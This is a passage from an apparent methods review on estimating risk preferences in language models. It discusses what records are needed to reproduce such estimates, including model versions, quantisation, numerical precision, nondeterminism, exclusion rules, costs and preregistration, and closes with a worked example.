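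The evidence supports using "preference" only in a narrow sense. "This model prefers the safer portfolio" is a fair description to the extent that the preference holds across menus, option orders and wordings. Gemma 4 meets only part of that standard. Its estimated β barely changed between wordings or between sets of two-option menus, but it puts nearly all its probability on one label when the two portfolios are identical, and its independence score was the lowest of the twelve models. Where a preference does hold, it predicts what the model will choose when someone delegates a similar decision to it, whether or not the model would strive for anything. "This model cares about other people's money" is a stronger claim because it implies similar behaviour in a division task and in a game, and the three models that Abels and colleagues tested behaved differently in the two. Accuracy of 94 per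 cent on held-out choices does not support the even stronger claim that a model wants an outcome.

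## What it takes to reproduce an estimate

Reproducing an estimate can mean rerunning the analysis on saved answers, drawing new answers from the same model, repeating the study after the provider has changed or withdrawn the model, or looking for the same result in another model. Each of these requires different records.

| Attempt | What the original researchers must keep |
|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | Raw responses, menu files, parsing and exclusion rules, estimation code and its seeds |
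| Draw new answers | The records above, plus exact prompts, a dated model identifier or the weights, and decoding settings |
| Repeat after the model has changed | The records above, plus query dates and results from a model that can't change |
| Try another model | Prompts, menus and code that work with other models, and a criterion for what counts as the same result |

### Rerunning the analysis

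A second researcher who analyses the same answers should get the same estimate, apart from small differences if the estimator uses random numbers. To measure these differences, Helzner refitted all 20 of his experimental conditions with stricter settings for the sampling algorithm. The slope of GPT-4o's sensitivity on temperature in the insurance task changed from −24.6 to −24.8.

Reanalysis can also expose mistakes. An earlier draft of Helzner's paper inflated some slopes by a factor of exactly 1.25. A slope is a covariance divided by a variance. With five temperatures, code that divides by 4 to get the covariance and by 5 to get the variance returns 5/4 of the correct slope, so −24.6 becomes −30.8. Helzner fixed and documented the error. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi and colleagues give the average share of curves that never dipped as 59.5 per cent in a table and 58.1 per cent in a figure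 caption. The 16 scores in the table average 59.5, so the number in the caption is probably left over from an earlier version.

Researchers should save the raw text of each answer, because a later reader may want to parse it differently. For runs without reasoning, Ajayi and colleagues describe saving only the vote counts for each pair, so a later reader would be unable to parse the answers again.

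Reproducing an estimate also requires knowing which menus were excluded and why. Buchanan and Foster selected 680 menus for the open-weight models, but their estimate for Llama 3.1 8B uses only 200. They say these are the menus left after parsing and completeness filters, but do not give the thresholds. A completeness filter seems an unlikely cause, because Llama 3.1 70B put more probability than the 8B model on tokens other than A and B, yet its estimate uses all 680 menus. Perhaps they ran the smaller model on fewer menus. The menu file and filter code would show why the count is lower. This matters because the 8B model is the one whose β varied by a factor of 60 between prompts.

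### Drawing new answers from the same model

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary by chance from one run to the next. If a model chooses a gamble half the time, the shares choosing it in two runs of 100 draws will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in 20. A move from 50 to 60 per cent could therefore be due to chance alone.

Larger differences can come from how the researchers ran the model. Ross and colleagues list a version for each of their nine models, but they quantised the four open-weight ones to 4 bits, which saves memory by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. They used GPTQ, a method that adjusts the remaining weights to offset each rounding error, using sample text to decide which errors matter most. The identifiers in their table lead to the original weights, so a researcher who misses the footnote about quantisation will test a slightly different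 model. Three of the four quantised models failed every competence test, and the published results can't show whether the original weights would have passed.

A replication also has to use the same rule for reading the answer. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of every token that spells the label, ignoring spaces and capitalization. For Llama 3.1, there are seven such tokens for A and eight for B. Counting only the capital letters would give a slightly different logit gap.

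Numerical precision can also matter. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If both logits fall in that range, rounding them can change the gap between them by up to 0.125. One extra percentage point of return moves Llama 3.1 8B's gap by 0.039, so rounding could shift the gap as much as about three extra points would. Such errors mostly average out over hundreds of menus, but they can determine the result of a single comparison. Buchanan and Foster started a 32-bit run to test whether rounding explained two failed continuity tests in a fine-tuned version of this model, but didn't finish it.

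### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. On a hosted service, though, the logits can change slightly from one request to the next. Ross and colleagues drew ten answers per setting at temperature 0 and saw no variation, but for any one menu, ten identical answers are still compatible with a different answer up to 26 per cent of the time.

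Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A language model's logits depend on a vast number of such sums. Hosted services batch requests from many customers, and the software may split up the sums differently for a batch of 3 than for a batch of 60. The logits for a prompt can therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is. They can also change if the provider sends the request to a different type of chip.

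Small shifts in the logits between runs change the answer only when two logits are almost equal, as they are near an indifference point. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a shift can matter at many more points, because one changed word can lead to different text from there on. Fixing the seed fixes only the sampler's random draws, so the logits can still shift. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can fix and record the hardware, batch size and software version. Those who use a hosted service can only repeat some prompts and report how often the answers disagree.

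### After the provider changes the model

Buchanan and Foster used a fixed seed of 42 to construct the menus and schedule the queries. They refer readers to an appendix for hashes of the prompts and menus, but the appendix doesn't print them. A hash is a short code that changes if any character of the text changes, so it could confirm that a prompt matched the original but couldn't recover a lost one.

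A more serious problem is that they list a model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but queried it as "gemini-flash-lite-latest". Google can redirect such an alias to a newer model, and the same code will then query a different model without an error message. The alias may already have pointed to a later version when they ran the study in June 2026. Their identifier for GPT-4o, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, avoids this ambiguity because it includes a date. Ajayi and colleagues have a similar problem with an open-weight model, which they call Mistral-Small-3.1 in the text and Mistral-Small-2603 in the results table.

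Providers can withdraw dated versions too. Other researchers can then reanalyse the saved answers but can't collect new ones. For this reason, Cook and colleagues excluded proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude and studied only models that anyone can download. This makes their results easier to repeat but leaves out some of the most widely used systems. Downloadable models can still be hard to run. Cook and colleagues used the two large Llama 4 models in only some of their exercises because of their size and complexity. Ajayi and colleagues left out one accuracy check on GLM-4.5 Base because they couldn't get the H200 processors they needed.

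A compromise is to run an open-weight model alongside the proprietary ones. If a later team reproduces the original estimate with the open model but not with the proprietary one, the code is probably sound and the proprietary model has probably changed. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist of 45 questions for people who use language models to grade text. Its questions for users of a proprietary model cover whether they offer an open-source alternative, as well as the model's version, settings and date of access.

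### Finding the same result in another model

Researchers can't always treat two models identically. Buchanan and Foster end their prompt with "I choose Option", placing those words at the start of the reply for open-weight models but at the end of the user's message for proprietary ones. Google's service returns token probabilities, so most consistency tests of its models needed one query per menu. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, they sampled 20 to 50 answers instead. These differences in method could account for part of any apparent difference between models.

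Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same result. Across Buchanan and Foster's twelve models, β kept the same sign but varied in size. Cook and colleagues report stronger inequality aversion than Ross and colleagues found, but they used newer models, a different game and a different estimator, so it is unclear which change was responsible. Running the 2024 prompts on the newer models, with the 2024 estimator, would isolate the effect of the models.

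### What a replication costs

Ajayi and colleagues made about 420,000 calls per model. The cost for one model was about $62 without reasoning and $593 with it. If those figures cover all the calls, each call cost about 0.015 cents without reasoning and 0.14 cents with it. Reasoning costs more because providers charge for the tokens a model writes before its answer. At these prices, repeating the experiment with 50 wordings would cost about $3,100 without reasoning and almost $30,000 with it.

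Many of the calls without reasoning probably added little information, because Ajayi and colleagues asked each question ten times in each order at temperature 0, where repeated answers should nearly always agree. Asking once in each order would have cost about $6, and the savings would have paid for nine more wordings.

### Analysts' choices

Low prices also let researchers try many versions of a study, and each choice multiplies the number of possible results. Buchanan and Foster used three prompts and two sets of menus, and tested models with and without written reasoning, which makes 12 possible combinations for Llama 3.1 8B. They report five, with values of β from 0.00015 to 0.0096, but a less open researcher could publish only the most striking one. Adding a second exclusion rule and a second utility function would bring the number of combinations to 48.

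Exclusion rules can change a study drastically. To check their ladders of improved outcomes, Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 9 passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. They kept the inconclusive ones, arguing that ten trials per step were too few to demand statistical significance at all six steps. Keeping only the ladders that passed would have left at most nine, instead of the 100 that survived all the checks. A few other outcomes never became ladders because of errors in calls to Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the ladders. Running the same prompts again would produce different ladders, so a replication needs the original file.

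The random seed can affect an estimate much less than the method used to choose the menus. Buchanan and Foster drew ten random sets of menus, each with its own seed, and their estimates of Qwen 3 8B's position bias ranged from −1.06 to −0.92 logits. With the D-optimal menus, the estimate was +0.30.

Preregistration limits a researcher's freedom to pick the version of an experiment with the best result. Before collecting data, the researcher publishes the prompts, menus, exclusion rules, utility function and main comparison. This works only if they haven't already seen the results, which is hard to guarantee with language models because anyone can run a $62 experiment in private and then register the version that worked. A partial remedy is to register a rule for drawing new menus, with a seed taken from a public lottery held after the registration date. The researcher could still have a good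 idea of what to expect, but couldn't have tested those exact menus before registering.

The alternative is to report every specification. A reader who sees all 48 estimates can tell whether β is positive in 47 of them or only in 25. But the researcher still decides which specifications to include, and a long list of poor ones can obscure a good one. It is better to register one main specification and report the others beside it. Chehbouni and colleagues' checklist covers part of this by having researchers state which models, prompts and settings they tried, whether they reported the results, and when they stopped.

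### Software and released code

Software can automatically save much of the record needed to reproduce an estimate. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that turns a human study into a Python program for simulated participants. The program presents information with a Show command and poses questions with an Ask command. The software records each participant's configuration, the text shown to the model, the model's raw output and the parsed response.

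By default, the software keeps earlier questions and answers in the model's context. A researcher who wants independent choices must set remember=False for each question.

The framework can also build a program from a published paper and flag details that are missing, unclear or contradictory. Twelve social scientists each tried it on a study they knew and reviewed 98 flagged issues in total, or about eight per study. Some flags may have been the software's misreadings, but there were enough to suggest that published methods often don't tell a replicator exactly what to do.

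The economic studies differ in what they release. Helzner names a repository, a tagged version of its code and a permanent archive copy, and lists the software versions, seeds and configuration files. Ross and colleagues say they release an evaluation suite. Buchanan and Foster describe a replication package that includes fine-tuned weights and evaluation outputs. The last two papers give no link, so a reader would have to search for these materials or ask the authors.

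### A minimal record

The record below is invented, but it contains enough information to recompute one estimate of β. It uses three menus instead of hundreds so readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-8B, revision 4c1e, bf16 weights, not quantised |
| Run | 14 September 2026, one prompt per batch, hardware and software versions in a saved file |
| Prompt | "Option A: expected return {m1}%, standard deviation {s1}%. Option B: expected return {m2}%, standard deviation {s2}%. Reply A or B." |
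| Measurement | Logit of "A" minus logit of "B" for the first token of the reply, capital letters only |
| Decoding and seeds | None, because the logits come from one run per prompt and the file lists every menu |
| Exclusions | Drop a menu if A and B together receive less than 50 per cent of the probability in either order |
| Units | Returns and standard deviations in percentage points, with R = σ² + μ² |
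| Estimator | Half the difference between the two gaps, then least squares on Δμ and ΔR without an intercept, and β = −θ₂/θ₁ |

The menu file lists each portfolio's return followed by its standard deviation.

| Menu | Option A | Option B | Gap | Gap after swapping | Lowest probability on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 20 | 5, 10 | 2.9 | −1.5 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 12, 45 | 10, 30 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
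| 3 | 12, 45 | 5, 20 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.72 |

For a hosted model that does not expose its logits, the file would contain the raw replies instead of the gaps. The record would also need the temperature, the top-p and reasoning settings, and the model version that the service returned with each reply.

All three menus pass the exclusion rule. The corrected gap for menu 1 is (2.9 + 1.5)/2 = 2.2, and the other two are −1.0 and −0.1. The differences in return are 7, 2 and 7, and the differences in R are 419, 1,169 and 1,744. Least squares then requires

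102θ₁ + 17,479θ₂ = 12.7

17,479θ₁ + 4,583,658θ₂ = −421.6

where 102 is the sum of the squared differences in return, and the other numbers are the corresponding sums of squares and products. The solution is θ₁ = 0.405 and θ₂ = −0.00164, so κ is 0.405 and β is 0.0040.

Without the gaps after swapping, a reader would have to fit 2.9, −0.4 and 0.5 and would get a β of 0.0031. If the record left out the exclusion rule and the reader guessed a threshold of 90 per cent, menu 3 would drop out and β would be 0.0038. A reader who entered the returns and standard deviations as fractions would get a β of 0.40.
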